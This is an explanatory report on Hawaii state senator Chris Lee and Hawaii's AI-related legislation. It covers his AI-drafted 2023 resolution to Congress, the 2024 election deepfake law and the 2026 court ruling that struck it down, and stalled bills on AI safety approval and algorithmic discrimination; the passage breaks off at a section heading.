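# Hawaii State Senator Chris Lee's deepfake and AI legislation

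## Chris Lee and the 2023 resolution on the risks of AI

Chris Lee, a Democratic state senator in Hawaii, was the only sponsor of a 2023 resolution asking Congress to weigh the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence. AI software wrote most of the resolution, and both chambers of the Hawaii Legislature adopted it. The legislature later passed Act 191, a 2024 law on election deepfakes (images, videos or recordings made or altered with software so that a person seems to say or do something they did not). A court struck down the law in 2026. The legislature also considered bills on safety approval for AI and on discrimination by automated systems. Lee's role in these other measures varies, because other senators introduced several of them.

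Lee grew up in Kailua, on the windward side of Oahu, and first won a seat in the state House in 2008. He raised $61,478 to Republican Quentin Kawananakoa's $155,929 and won by about 2,500 votes (Ballotpedia, *Chris Lee (Hawaii)*). He represented House District 51 until 2020, then moved to the Senate to represent District 25, which includes Kailua, Waimānalo and Hawaii Kai. He won again in November 2026 (Hense, 2026, *2026 Hawaii General Election Results*). His official biography from his House years, on the Hawaii State Legislature site, is mostly about energy and civil rights. Lee chaired the House energy and environment committee from 2012 to 2018 and later the Judiciary Committee, was a spokesperson for the 2013 campaign for same-sex marriage, and worked on the law that commits Hawaii to fully renewable electricity.

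Lee, who sponsored the 2023 AI resolution, no longer sits on the Senate's Labor and Technology committee. He was its vice chair when the resolution came up and still held that post in August 2025, when he also chaired Transportation and Culture and the Arts, according to the Public Access Room's *Senators' Pictures & Profiles, 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2025). By the end of January 2026, he was chair of Water, Land, Culture and the Arts and vice chair of Public Safety and Military Affairs, according to the Public Access Room's *Senators' Pictures & Profiles, 2026 Regular Session* (2026). He keeps the Water, Land, Culture and the Arts chair for the session that opens on 20 January 2027, according to Maui Now's *Maui Senators identified for committee chair and vice chair assignments* (2026). Big Island Now's fuller list, *Hawaiʻi Senate leadership, committee appointments announced for 34th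 Legislature* (2026), also lists him as an ordinary member of the public safety committee, with no leadership title and no seat on Labor and Technology.

### How bills and resolutions move

The legislator who formally puts forward a Hawaii bill is called its introducer. A bill often has a companion with the same text in the other chamber. After a first reading, the chamber's leaders refer the bill to one or more committees. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing, and the members then vote to pass, amend or defer the bill. If it clears its committees, the whole chamber votes on it. A bill that passes then goes to the other chamber, where it goes through committees again. If the second chamber changes the text, both chambers must agree on a single version before the bill goes to the governor.

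Bills tend to die in committee, without any vote against them on the floor. To defer a bill is to set it aside, and that usually finishes it for the session. A chair who never schedules a hearing gets the same result with less paperwork. (Deferring a measure to a named date is another matter: the committee is only postponing its vote.)

Resolutions go through referral, committee and the floor much as bills do, but they do not go to the governor and do not have the force of law. Both chambers must adopt a concurrent resolution, while a simple resolution needs only one. Beth Fukumoto, a former member of the Hawaii House, wrote in the news outlet Civil Beat during the 2023 session that most resolutions were "just strongly worded suggestions". She counted 881 that year, more than half of them companions or duplicates.

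### Lee's technology measures before 2023

In 2012, Lee was interested in attracting more technology. On his campaign website that year, excerpted by Ballotpedia, he invited voters to picture the West Oahu plain as a centre for film production and computer-generated special effects.

Five years later, Lee took up what automation might do to people's incomes. He introduced House Concurrent Resolution 89, which declared that every family in Hawaii deserves basic financial security and asked two state departments to set up a working group on how to provide it. The Hawaii House of Representatives' *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1471* (2017), the reviewing committees' report, describes the resolution's aim as addressing "income inequality and economic survival in a post-automation economy". The ideas for study included universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everybody. In a Reddit post reprinted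 by Common Dreams (2017), Lee said the purpose was "to start a conversation about our future". The resolution succeeded by that measure, since the legislature adopted it on 5 May 2017 and national outlets covered it. Lee told a reporter the attention was "a bit unexpected", according to Civil Beat's *Is Hawaii Ready for a Guaranteed Basic Income* (2017). LegiScan's *HI HR51* (2017), the entry for a House-only twin that never left committee, lists Lee first among nine sponsors, including Fukumoto, then a Republican.

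The next year Lee co-sponsored House Bill 2686, which would have banned the sale of video games with paid random rewards to anyone under 21. These rewards, called loot boxes, are packages of items that players buy with real money without knowing what is inside. Critics compared them to gambling, and the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Bills target video games with rewards for a price* covered four bills on them. LegiScan's *HI HB2686* (2018) lists eight sponsors, with Representative Sean Quinlan first. The House referred the bill to two committees on 29 January 2018 and took no further action. The Senate companion bill got as far as the House committees.

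### What the AI resolution contains

On 10 March 2023 Lee offered the same text as Senate Concurrent Resolution 179, for both chambers, and Senate Resolution 123, for the Senate alone. Filing both lets the Senate adopt its own resolution even if the House ignores the concurrent one.

The Hawaii Senate's *Urging Congress to Begin a Discussion Considering the Benefits and Risks* (2023) follows the usual format of "whereas" clauses that give reasons and "resolved" clauses that make requests. The six whereas clauses include the line "with great power comes great responsibility". The first risk they raise is that machines could replace workers in many industries, too suddenly for new jobs to make up for the old ones. The clause on bias gives the example of a hiring algorithm that learns from records of past discrimination and goes on rejecting applicants from the same groups. The privacy and security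 concerns range from identity theft and blackmail to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The essay describes unintended consequences as "perhaps the most significant danger". It argues that more powerful and autonomous machines are harder to predict in complex situations, so they might cause accidents or even start conflicts. A final clause makes broad, largely uncontroversial recommendations for research, standards, transparency and accountability.

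The resolution's first resolved clause urges Congress to begin a discussion. The second discloses that AI software, which it does not name, generated all the whereas clauses "in a matter of seconds" from the prompt "write an essay explaining the potential dangers of artificial intelligence". It adds that knowing this should alert policymakers to the power and potential dangers of the technology.

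The disclosure covers only the clauses above it, so a person presumably wrote the requests. One is for a thorough evaluation of possible checks on AI because, according to the resolution, older remedies for "overreach by technological software" are becoming outdated. Another is for national leaders to examine AI in military technology and in public-sector identification, such as police systems. The last substantive request is for universal, easily understood safety guidelines, "such as Isaac Asimov's three rules of robotics", or other guidelines to limit AI's role in the use of force.

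Asimov's rules come from science fiction of the 1940s. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. The rules are easy to understand, but taken literally, the ban on injury would keep AI out of any use of force against people, which goes much further than limiting it. Asimov also based many of his plots on ways the rules fail. They are little help with the resolution's hiring example, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

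### How it passed

Two Senate committees considered the resolution on 31 March 2023. The public safety committee passed it 5–0. Labor and Technology passed it 3–0, with Lee voting in favor and two members absent, according to LegiScan's *HI SCR179* (2023). In the House, the Higher Education and Technology Committee deferred it for a day and then approved it 9–0, and the Finance Committee approved it 12–0 on 19 April. The House adopted it on 24 April with no votes against.

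The resolution drew little testimony from outside the legislature. The two Senate committees received testimony from one individual, in support, according to the Hawaii Senate's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1688* (2023). The House technology committee also heard from one individual in support.

The resolution's only setback came from the correction of what looks like a typing error. The Finance Committee made a single change, which it described in the Hawaii House of Representatives' *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2241* (2023) as technical and nonsubstantive. The Hawaii Senate's text of Resolution 123 has "through evaluation" and the amended version has "thorough evaluation", so the committee probably just added a missing letter, in a clause that the software did not write. The change meant that the two chambers had passed different texts. The Senate rejected the House version on 25 April, reversed that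 decision on 27 April and adopted the resolution in final form on 28 April.

### What a machine-written warning is evidence of

The essay is very weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because the software wrote it in response to a prompt for dangers. It would very likely have written an equally fluent essay on why such fears are overblown if asked. The resolution's title mentions benefits as well as risks, but the prompt was only about dangers, and the essay includes little more than a few polite phrases about benefits. The four dangers may still be real, but each needs support beyond the fact that a program could list it.

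The device works better as a demonstration of what the software could do. In early 2023 a legislator could get several hundred words of passable legislative prose in seconds, and readers who had not reached the disclosure would have had little reason to suspect it. The committees' use of the text shows this more forcefully than the disclosure does. Within about five weeks, committees in both chambers had adopted parts of the software's answer to a one-line prompt as formal findings about AI. The two Senate committees took their findings almost word for word from its closing clause. The House technology committee did much the same with the opening clause and the list of dangers, in the Hawaii House of Representatives' *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2169* (2023). Neither report identifies the source of the sentences.

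The House committee changed one detail for the worse. The software's text had attributed biased decisions to biased training data, which is a fair summary of a well-known problem, but the committee attributed them to "programming decisions" instead.

The whereas clauses are weak evidence of Lee's own views. Lee endorsed the text in a general way by offering it under his own name, but the software chose and ranked the dangers, so it would be a mistake to quote the line about unintended consequences as his considered opinion. The committee reports contain no remarks from Lee that would clarify his views.

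The requests are a better guide to Lee's concerns, though an aide may have drafted them. They focus on governments' use of AI to identify people, police and fight wars. The software's essay doesn't discuss police identification and mentions conflict only as a possible accident. Job loss appears only in the essay. There is good reason to think Lee cared about automation and work, but it comes from the 2017 resolution, which he introduced and explained in his own words.

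### A request that binds nobody

The resolution required nothing of anyone. Fukumoto says that many resolutions start as ideas that could not win enough support as bills, and that if legislators really wanted a state department to do something, they could pass a law. This criticism applies less to resolutions addressed to Congress, because Hawaii's legislature cannot order Congress to do anything. Fukumoto also points out that a resolution is the most influence state lawmakers have over governments outside Hawaii. She called Lee's "perhaps most interesting of all" those addressed to Congress that year.

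That defence covers only part of the text. Military AI is plainly a federal matter, but Hawaii can write rules for its own police, and it could have begun to address identification technology itself instead of leaving the question to "national leaders". The unanimous votes are also weak evidence of how strongly legislators supported the resolution. They risked nothing by agreeing that Congress should have a discussion, and the only witness at each stage was supportive, so no one had to answer an objection.

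The remaining hope for the resolution, as in 2017, was that it would start a conversation, but there is little record of what followed. On 22 May 2023 the Senate sent out certified copies, which under the resolution's terms were to go to the leaders of both parties in Congress and to Hawaii's delegation. LegiScan's history ends there and lists no reply from Congress. This is weak evidence that Congress didn't reply, because the history records the Hawaii Legislature's actions and might not have included a letter from Washington.

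## The 2024 election deepfake law and the ruling that struck it down

Lee voted for Act 191, Hawaii's law on election deepfakes, but did not introduce it. The law began as Senate Bill 2687, and the Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *Bills Passed by the Hawaii State Legislature Regular Session of 2024* (2024) lists two introducers, Karl Rhoads and Angus McKelvey, both Democrats. Lee did not sit on the Judiciary Committee, which Rhoads chaired, or on the conference committee that settled the final text, so he voted on the bill only on the floor, on 5 March and 1 May 2024. Both votes were 24 to 1 with no senators excused. LegiScan's *HI SB2687* (2024) lists Brenton Awa, a Republican, as the only opponent each time, so Lee voted yes in both. The committee reports on the bill contain no remarks from Lee.

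Two related bills did not become law. Representative Trish La Chica wrote House Bill 1766, and Rhoads introduced its companion, Senate Bill 2396. The companion would have banned election messages that the sender knew, or should have known, were fraudulent deepfakes of a candidate or party, according to Plural Policy's *SB 2396* (2024). Rhoads's committee deferred it on 9 February. The House passed La Chica's bill and sent it to the Senate in March, according to LegiPlex's *Hawaii House Bill HB1766* (2024), but SB 2687 became law instead. La Chica sat on the conference committee for SB 2687. In a statement carried by Hawaii House Democrats, she thanked Rhoads and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, for "early partnership in drafting this bill".

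### What the law prohibited

Act 191 restricted what it called materially deceptive media. The enacted text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Elections* (2024), applied this term only to advertisements that showed a person saying or doing something they did not, that a reasonable viewer or listener would likely believe, and that were made with AI or other "digital technology".

Hawaii's election law uses "advertisement" to mean almost any communication that identifies a candidate or ballot question, even by implication, and takes a side. An ordinary person's unpaid post can qualify.

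From the first working day of February in each even-numbered year until the general election, the law made it illegal to "recklessly distribute" such media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or chances, or of changing how people vote. The law did not define recklessness, which in criminal law usually means knowingly taking a serious risk. Someone who suspected that a clip was fake and shared it anyway could be reckless without intending to fool anybody.

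The media was legal if it carried a disclaimer. Broadcasters, cable operators and satellite providers were exempt unless they had helped create it. Online platforms and makers of AI tools were also exempt, unless the platform knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident.

A first offence was a petty misdemeanor, the lowest grade of crime in Hawaii. A second offence within five years of a conviction was a misdemeanor, and an offence committed with intent to cause violence or bodily harm was a class C felony. The state's Campaign Spending Commission could also impose fines. The person depicted could sue for damages, and so could any organization representing voters whom the deepfake was likely to deceive. Both of them, the commission, government lawyers and any candidate likely to suffer injury could ask a court to order the distributor to stop. Defying such an order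 could cost $1,000 a day.

The law took effect on 3 July 2024, when Governor Josh Green signed it, because its last section made it effective on approval. LegiScan dates its passage to 5 July, when the legislature logged the governor's message. The ban therefore covered about four months of the 2024 campaign and was then inactive until 2 February 2026.

### A satirical video in October

Suppose that in October 2024 somebody used AI to make a video of a state House candidate announcing a plan to pave over a popular beach, and posted it with the caption "Vote her out." October is inside the restricted period, the caption makes the video an advertisement, and the candidate never gave the speech. The remaining question is whether a reasonable viewer would believe the video. If it is obviously unrealistic, for example because she is riding a giant turtle, it probably doesn't violate the law. If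 it realistically shows her speaking at a lectern, the maker could face prosecution, a fine and a lawsuit from the candidate. A friend who reshared the video could also be liable, because the law defined "distribute" as conveying information by any means.

The same video was legal if it carried the required disclaimer, but a label reading "satire" was not enough. The disclaimer had to tell viewers that the video had been manipulated by technical means and showed things that did not happen. It had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. If the maker had altered real footage, the video also had to direct viewers to the original.

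### How the drafts changed

The bill's scope narrowed as it moved through the legislature, and its state-of-mind requirement became much looser. *Relating to Elections* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2024), as Rhoads and McKelvey introduced it in January, covered any information and exempted nobody, but it was mainly aimed at people who set out to deceive voters. The Senate Judiciary Committee made the first changes (Hawaii Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), and the conference committee made the last (Hawaii State Legislature, 2024).

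| Version | State of mind | Media covered | Who was exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced, January | Knows the depiction is false and intends to harm a candidate or sway voters by deceiving them (or "reasonably" knows and intends) | Any information | Nobody |
| Senate draft, March | Knowledge replaces intent | Advertisements | Broadcasters that federal law obliges to run the material unedited |
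| Final, May | Recklessness | Advertisements | Broadcasters, cable and satellite companies, platforms and AI toolmakers, with limits |

The enacted ban also dropped the original requirement that the distributor aim to sway voters "by deceiving" them. That change weakened the law as a regulation of speech, since intent to deceive is a large part of what separates fraud from an ordinary mistake or a joke.

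### The argument over the bill

The bill's supporters had a recent example in the robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the January 2024 presidential primary. Civil Beat's *Lawmakers move to curb use of deepfakes in political ads* (2024) describes legislators as alarmed that something similar could happen in Hawaii. La Chica told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that a winning candidate for the legislature often needs only about 3,000 votes, and that a deepfake in the last hours before an election could swing the few votes that decide the race. Rhoads called the Senate bills "an important first step" in Civil Beat's *Hawaii legislators seek to crack down on AI generated political misinformation* (2024).

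La Chica makes a strong argument for a ban lasting a few days, or perhaps weeks, because a correction that arrives after the polls close is useless. But Act 191's ban lasted about nine months, and a candidate targeted by a deepfake in March has until August or November to reply.

The robocall that helped inspire the law also may not fall under it. After the Judiciary Committee limited the bill to advertisements, it covered only messages that took a side on a candidate or ballot question, and a fake Biden telling people to stay at home arguably doesn't take a side on either.

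Unlike Lee's 2023 resolution, which had one supportive witness at each hearing, SB 2687 met opposition. The Judiciary Committee heard support from the Campaign Spending Commission, the League of Women Voters of Hawaii, two labor organizations, the Motion Picture Association and one individual. The Hawaii Association of Broadcasters, a group called Surfing 4 Truth and sixty individuals opposed the bill. The committee's report lists the opponents but not their reasons. The fullest argument against the law, made in court a year later, was that political satire is protected speech and that the state already had laws against defamation and election fraud.

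### Babylon Bee v. Lopez

On 4 June 2025, the satirical news site The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics and religion to about 7,500 Facebook followers, sued Attorney General Anne Lopez, the members of the Campaign Spending Commission and Honolulu's prosecutor. Both plaintiffs planned to post altered images about Hawaii's 2026 elections and refused to add a disclaimer. O'Brien's planned posts included an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing Governor Green and others of Green holding signs with messages such as "Free speech is cancelled".

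In its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for the plaintiffs on every claim, based on the written record and without a trial. The order came on Friday, 30 January 2026, and the ban was due to resume the following Monday.

The State first argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had no real injury to complain of. To sue before the law was enforced against them, they had to show that they intended to engage in arguably protected speech, that the law arguably prohibited it and that they faced a credible threat of enforcement. The State conceded the first point. On the second, it argued that Act 191 covered only plain appeals to vote for or against somebody, and that no reasonable viewer would believe content labelled as satire. The court declined to read "advertisement" so narrowly. It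 also noted that people had mistaken Babylon Bee articles for real news and that fact-checkers had examined them.

This meant the satirists had to argue that their jokes were believable, while the State insisted that no sensible person would believe them. The court's evidence on this point is weak, because some readers being fooled doesn't prove that a reasonable reader would be. Its remark that O'Brien's images "look remarkably like" Green is weaker still, because a picture can look exactly like the governor and still be an obvious joke when he is holding a sign that reads "Satire and parody require labels". But at this stage the plaintiffs needed only an arguable case.

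The State maintained that the law did not reach the plaintiffs' posts but never promised not to enforce it against them. The court treated the lack of a promise as enough to show a threat of enforcement, and the number of private parties who could sue added to that threat. The State also argued that O'Brien faced no danger because she planned to keep quiet. The court answered that self-censorship is itself an injury and that the Supreme Court allows a "hold your tongue and challenge now" approach.

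### Why the law failed strict scrutiny

Courts generally apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The State conceded that Act 191 regulated speech by subject matter, since it applied only to speech about candidates and ballot questions. It also conceded that the law treated speakers differently. A broadcaster, for example, could air a fake that O'Brien could not post. The State denied that the law favored any viewpoint.

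The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii agreed that Act 191's text was viewpoint-neutral but thought its enforcement would not be, because no candidate sues over a fake that helps them. The court overlooked that a fake endorsement of one candidate hurts the other, and that the law let any candidate likely to suffer injury seek an order against it.

The disclaimer requirement did not make the law constitutional, and the opinion records no separate defence of the disclaimer from the State. The court treated the requirement as another restriction on content, because forcing people to add a message changes what they are saying. It quoted a 2025 ruling from a federal court in California, *Kohls v. Bonta*, that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". Act 191 also did not fit the old exceptions for defamation and fraud, because those usually require actual harm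 and the Act required only a risk of harm.

The court agreed with the State that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, citing the State's experts on how deepfakes confuse voters and reduce trust in news. But it noted that nothing in the record showed that the legislature had considered real examples, and that no study before the court confirmed the legislature's claimed link between deepfakes and election violence.

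The law failed because the State could not show that it needed to restrict speech. The plaintiffs offered several alternatives:

- **Counterspeech.** Hawaii could correct fakes publicly or keep a database of them. The State's expert said that deepfakes are too realistic and spread too fast for corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written misinformation has the same features and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread.
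- **Education.** The State called this less effective, but its own expert agreed that media literacy helps people to spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would take more resources. The court answered that a state cannot restrict speech to save money or effort.
- **Existing law.** Hawaii already bans knowingly spreading false information about when, where or how to vote, and already allows suits for defamation. The State had little direct reply, and elsewhere in its brief it conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted would also be defamation.

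The finding on counterspeech is the most questionable part of the ruling. The court had explained that a judge does not weigh evidence at summary judgment, yet it found counterspeech viable "despite the competing evidence". Crowd-sourced fact-checking also seems a poor answer to a fake that appears the night before a vote. But the State would probably have lost anyway, because it had to show that existing laws were inadequate and offered no evidence that they were. Its lawyers also had little support in the bill's history, which did not show that anyone had considered a less restrictive option.

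### Overbreadth, vagueness and the injunction

The court also found the law overbroad, meaning that too many of its applications were unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. The State argued that overbreadth was the only test for a challenge to the whole law, and that the law passed it because its limits kept most applications lawful. The court rejected both arguments. The law did not define "digital technology", which could include any small edit to a photograph. At the hearing in December 2025, the State's lawyer conceded that the law covered a private message seen by only one person. This damaged the State's case because it is hard to explain how such a message threatens an election.

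The last claim was that the law was too vague to tell people what was illegal. The State had argued that the recklessness requirement limited the law's scope, but the court thought it made the vagueness worse, because speakers had to guess at the risk their posts created and officials could judge that risk according to their own politics. Reckless disregard is a familiar standard in libel cases brought by public figures, where it concerns whether a statement is false. Act 191 also applied it to the risk of changing how people vote. Campaign material is meant to change how people vote, so that part of the test excluded almost nothing.

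In its order, the court permanently barred the state defendants from enforcing Act 191 but did not mention the private lawsuits that the law also allowed. Anyone who brought one would still have to persuade another judge that the court's reasoning was wrong. The injunction was in place before the 2026 election season began, so the 2024 campaign was the only one in which the state could enforce the ban.

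### Could a narrower law survive?

The ruling leaves some room for a narrower law. The court accepted that the state has an interest in regulating election deepfakes and that Act 191 could constitutionally apply to defamation and fraud, but it objected to everything else the law covered. The California court had already made the same objection in *Kohls*, about a law "so elastic that it penalizes wholesale categories of speech".

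The plaintiffs suggested allowing suits only by candidates whom unprotected false speech had actually harmed. The opinion implies that a new law could also define the technology it covers, exclude private messages, and require proof that the distributor knew the depiction was false and meant voters to believe it. That proof requirement would restore much of the January draft. The law would need to exempt satire entirely, because both courts rejected the idea that requiring a label makes a restriction on jokes acceptable.

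Such a law would still face strict scrutiny because it would single out speech about elections, and the state would need the evidence about existing laws that it lacked in 2026. The law might also be of little use, because the closer a deepfake law gets to defamation law, the less it adds, except perhaps a faster way to get a court order.

Lee did introduce Senate Bill 2693 in 2024, and was listed first among its five introducers. The bill created a crime of using deception to solicit donations for disaster victims during a state of emergency, with penalties that rise with the sum involved. It passed 25 to 0 on the same day as the deepfake bill, according to the Hawaii Senate's *Senate Journal* (2024). Fraud is easier to legislate against because a court can count the money lost, while deepfakes also harm the voters they deceive but nobody can say afterwards how many votes they changed.

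The existing ban on false information about voting procedures is probably the safest model for a deepfake law. It is easy to check whether a polling place closes at seven, and no official has to judge what a post might do to a candidate's reputation. Such a law would cover a fake election official announcing the wrong date, but not a fake confession to bribery on the night before the vote, which is much closer to what La Chica was worried about.

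## Bills on AI safety approval and algorithmic discrimination

Hawaii's broadest AI bill of 2024 would have barred anyone from deploying an AI product in the state without proof that it was safe. Lee had no recorded part in that bill. In 2025 he co-introduced a bill against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unequal treatment of people in protected groups that results from an automated decision system. Both bills died in committee, and neither record contains remarks from Lee.

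### A state office for AI safety

Mike Gabbard sponsored the safety bill, Senate Bill 2572, which would have given the state's Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs a new Office of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation. LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024) lists one sponsor, a Democrat, and testimony from the trade association TechNet names Gabbard.

The Hawaii Legislature's bill *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins with existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. It cites 2023 open letters in which academics and industry leaders ranked these risks alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also lists more familiar problems such as bias, misinformation and cyberattacks.

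Gabbard's bill required the office to follow the precautionary principle. Under the bill's definition, government must act even when it is uncertain about the danger, and people who want to introduce an innovation must show that it does no harm. Government must also regulate any activity that creates a substantial possible risk, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative".

The governor would have appointed the office's executive director to a four-year term with the Senate's consent. The director could have written rules on how companies develop and use AI, set privacy and security standards, audited companies and collected complaints from the public. The office would also have sorted AI systems by risk, and developers of riskier products would have faced a higher burden of proof.

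Violators would have faced a fine for each day of each violation, but the bill left the amount blank. Hawaii drafts often contain blanks, and this one also left out the office's budget. Because the fines were daily, a maximum of $1,000 would have meant up to $365,000 for a violation lasting a year.

### Approval in the heading, proof in the text

The central section of SB 2572 is headed "prior written approval required", but the sentence under it only prohibits deploying a product without "submitting to the office affirmative proof establishing the product's safety". On that wording, a company could have launched a product as soon as it submitted its evidence. The bill did not direct the office to approve or reject products, though the office might have argued later that the evidence did not establish safety, or used its rule-making power to add a waiting period.

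The bill did not define "safe", "deploy" or "product". It used a federal statute's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. That definition would include spam filters. The requirement would have started on 1 July 2024, the first day of the office's funding, so companies would have had to submit filings when the office probably had no staff to review them.

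### The hearing of 15 February 2024

None of the seven people and organizations that sent testimony to the two Senate committees supported the bill as written. The state's chief information officer opposed it in *Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock* (Murdock, 2024) because AI was already part of phones, cars, banking and web browsers, and some forms had been in use for decades. He doubted that the state could find enough experts to staff the office, and expected that companies would have to update their filings monthly, weekly or even daily.

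Murdock suggested limiting the bill to generative AI, which produces text or images, and artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities. Companies deploying either would submit their internal controls for review. Anyone distributing an AI product that caused harm would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for the harm even if they had not been careless.

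The consumer affairs department's director, Nadine Ando, called the goal laudable but did not want the regulator in her department because it lacked the expertise. She recommended placing it in Murdock's office, which opposed the regulator.

The attorney general's department took no position on the bill but suggested five corrections. It noted the mismatch between the heading and the text, and proposed that the law explicitly require written approval and give the office the power to grant it. It also proposed defining "safe" as a determination that considers risk, harm and potential benefits. These changes would have made companies wait for permission, but they would also have let the office approve a risky product because it was useful, a factor that the bill's definition of the precautionary principle leaves out.

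TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that the meaning of "affirmative proof" was unclear and that daily fines would apply to rules not yet written. It thought the legislature should settle many of these questions instead of delegating them to a new agency. State Farm asked the committees to exclude insurers because the state's Insurance Division already regulates them. The Insights Association, a market research trade group, urged the committees to limit the bill to the highest-risk systems. It also asked them to exempt AI used against fraud, because its members were building such tools to catch a surge of AI-driven fraud in online surveys. This example suggests that delaying a product can also reduce safety.

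Travis Mandel, a computer scientist at the University of Hawaii at Hilo, feared that the bill would stop students from doing AI projects without individual written approval, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Legislature tackles artificial intelligence* (2024). In the same article, Mandel complained that the election deepfake bill "does not go far enough", so he did not oppose AI regulation in general.

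Both committees deferred SB 2572 that day. LegiScan lists no roll call, so it is unclear whether Lee took part. He had voted on his own resolution in Labor and Technology a year earlier. He was not that committee's vice chair when it deferred SB 2572, since witnesses addressed Senator Moriwaki in that role.

### The working group and the 2026 bill

The companion bill, House Bill 2176, which TechNet attributes to Representative Perruso, began with much the same text, but the first House committee to hear it had already replaced the safety office with a working group, which Murdock had recommended in January. Murdock, TechNet and State Farm all asked the Senate to do the same.

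The House's second draft, also published as the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), put Murdock in charge of the group. It reserved places for the state's chief energy officer and the university's president, among others, but none for a civil rights group. It also required the chair to invite the health care and travel industries. The group was to report at the end of 2024 and again by 1 December 2025. LegiScan's last entry for the bill is its referral to the House Finance Committee on 16 February 2024, so even the proposal that the critics preferred seems to have stalled, and it never reached the Senate, where Lee could have voted on it.

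Gabbard reintroduced the bill in January 2026 as Senate Bill 2923. LegiList's *SB 2923* (2026) names only Gabbard as sponsor, and nothing shows that Lee was involved. The text in Digital Democracy's *SB 2923* (2026), an entry in a database of bills and hearings, is almost identical to the 2024 version. It fixes a stray half-sentence, one of the five problems the attorney general raised, but leaves the other four. The heading still refers to written approval, and the amount of the fine is still blank. The Senate referred the bill to four committees on 30 January, and the database lists no hearing before it failed.

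### Lee's bill on algorithmic discrimination

Karl Rhoads, who co-introduced the deepfake law, first proposed a ban on discriminatory automated decisions in Senate Bill 2524 of 2024. LegiScan's *HI SB2524* (2024) lists Rhoads as the only sponsor and no action after 24 January, when the Senate referred it to committee. The entry also shows that the House companion, House Bill 1607, stopped at the same stage.

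Rhoads reintroduced the proposal in January 2025 as Senate Bill 59, this time with Lee and Stanley Chang as co-introducers, according to the policy tracker PRIA's *Relating to Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025). PRIA also lists David Alcos, a Republican House member, but this is almost certainly an error, because House members do not introduce Senate bills and BillTrack50 (2025) shows three sponsors. The bill addressed algorithmic discrimination, which Lee's 2023 resolution had illustrated with biased hiring software.

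The Hawaii Legislature's bill *Relating to Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) protects access to "important life opportunities": credit, insurance, education, employment, housing and places open to the public. It covers decisions that rest wholly or significantly on machine learning, AI or similar techniques. These include decisions about who gets an opportunity, such as whether to approve a loan, and who hears about it, such as who sees an advertisement for a flat.

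A business had to comply if it held personal information on more than 25,000 Hawaii residents or averaged more than $15 million a year in gross receipts. Data brokers and companies that made these decisions on another's behalf also had to comply.

SB 59 prohibited decisions based on race, religion, sex, disability, source of income and several other traits. It also prohibited practices that had the effect of discriminating, so a company could violate the bill's terms without intending to. The bill required companies to audit for unequal effects based on genetic information but did not prohibit discrimination on that ground. It left out age entirely, which is a strange omission in a bill that covers hiring.

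Companies had three main duties:

- **Notice.** They had to explain what personal information they used, where it came from and which service providers received it. All this had to fit on one printed page, in English and every other language with at least 500 speakers in the state.
- **Audit.** Every year they had to test their systems for discrimination and fix the risks they found. They also had to keep a record of each eligibility decision for five years, including the data, the algorithm and the result.
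- **Annual report.** They had to send the attorney general the audit results, along with their training data, their accuracy figures and whether anyone had complained.

The attorney general could seek up to $10,000 per violation. An injured person could sue for $100 to $10,000 per violation or for actual losses, whichever was greater, and a court could add punitive damages and legal fees. The bill also declared that any violation involving a person was a "concrete and particularized injury" to that person, apparently to prevent challenges to standing like the one the State raised in the deepfake case.

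### A tenant with a low score

Suppose a woman in Honolulu applies for an apartment and plans to pay part of the rent with a housing voucher. The landlord, a company with $20 million in annual receipts, buys a score for her from a screening firm whose software uses machine learning. Her score is below the landlord's cutoff, so the landlord turns her down.

SB 59 required a landlord who used an algorithmic score to screen a rental applicant to give her a one-page notice before using her information. After refusing her, the landlord had to tell her which factors the score depended on and let her see the information about her. If she found an eviction that belonged to somebody else with the same name, she could correct the error and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

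The bill granted human reconsideration only to people who had submitted corrections, so she had no right to it if the information was accurate. This is a serious gap, because her real complaint may be that the software gives too much weight to an old debt and too little to the voucher, which guarantees much of the rent. She would have to sue, arguing that the score had the effect of discriminating by source of income, and the audit records would be her best evidence.

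If she had applied to a couple renting out one flat, their business would probably have been too small for the bill to cover. The screening firm would still have had to comply, because the bill covered service providers of any size.

### No hearing for SB 59

The Senate referred SB 59 to Labor and Technology on 16 January 2025, with two more committees to follow. Lee was vice chair of Labor and Technology for at least part of the time it had the bill, but only the chair could schedule a hearing. Digital Democracy's *SB 59* (2025) lists no hearings. The bill carried over to the 2026 session on 8 December 2025 and then failed without a vote.

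The Hawaiʻi Civil Rights Commission, which enforces the state's discrimination laws, lists its position on SB 59 as "Support" in a list of bills in its *2026 Legislative Session* (2025). SB 59 did not get a hearing, so opponents had no opportunity to object on the record, but a similar bill in 2026 drew many objections.

### The 2026 consumer protection bill

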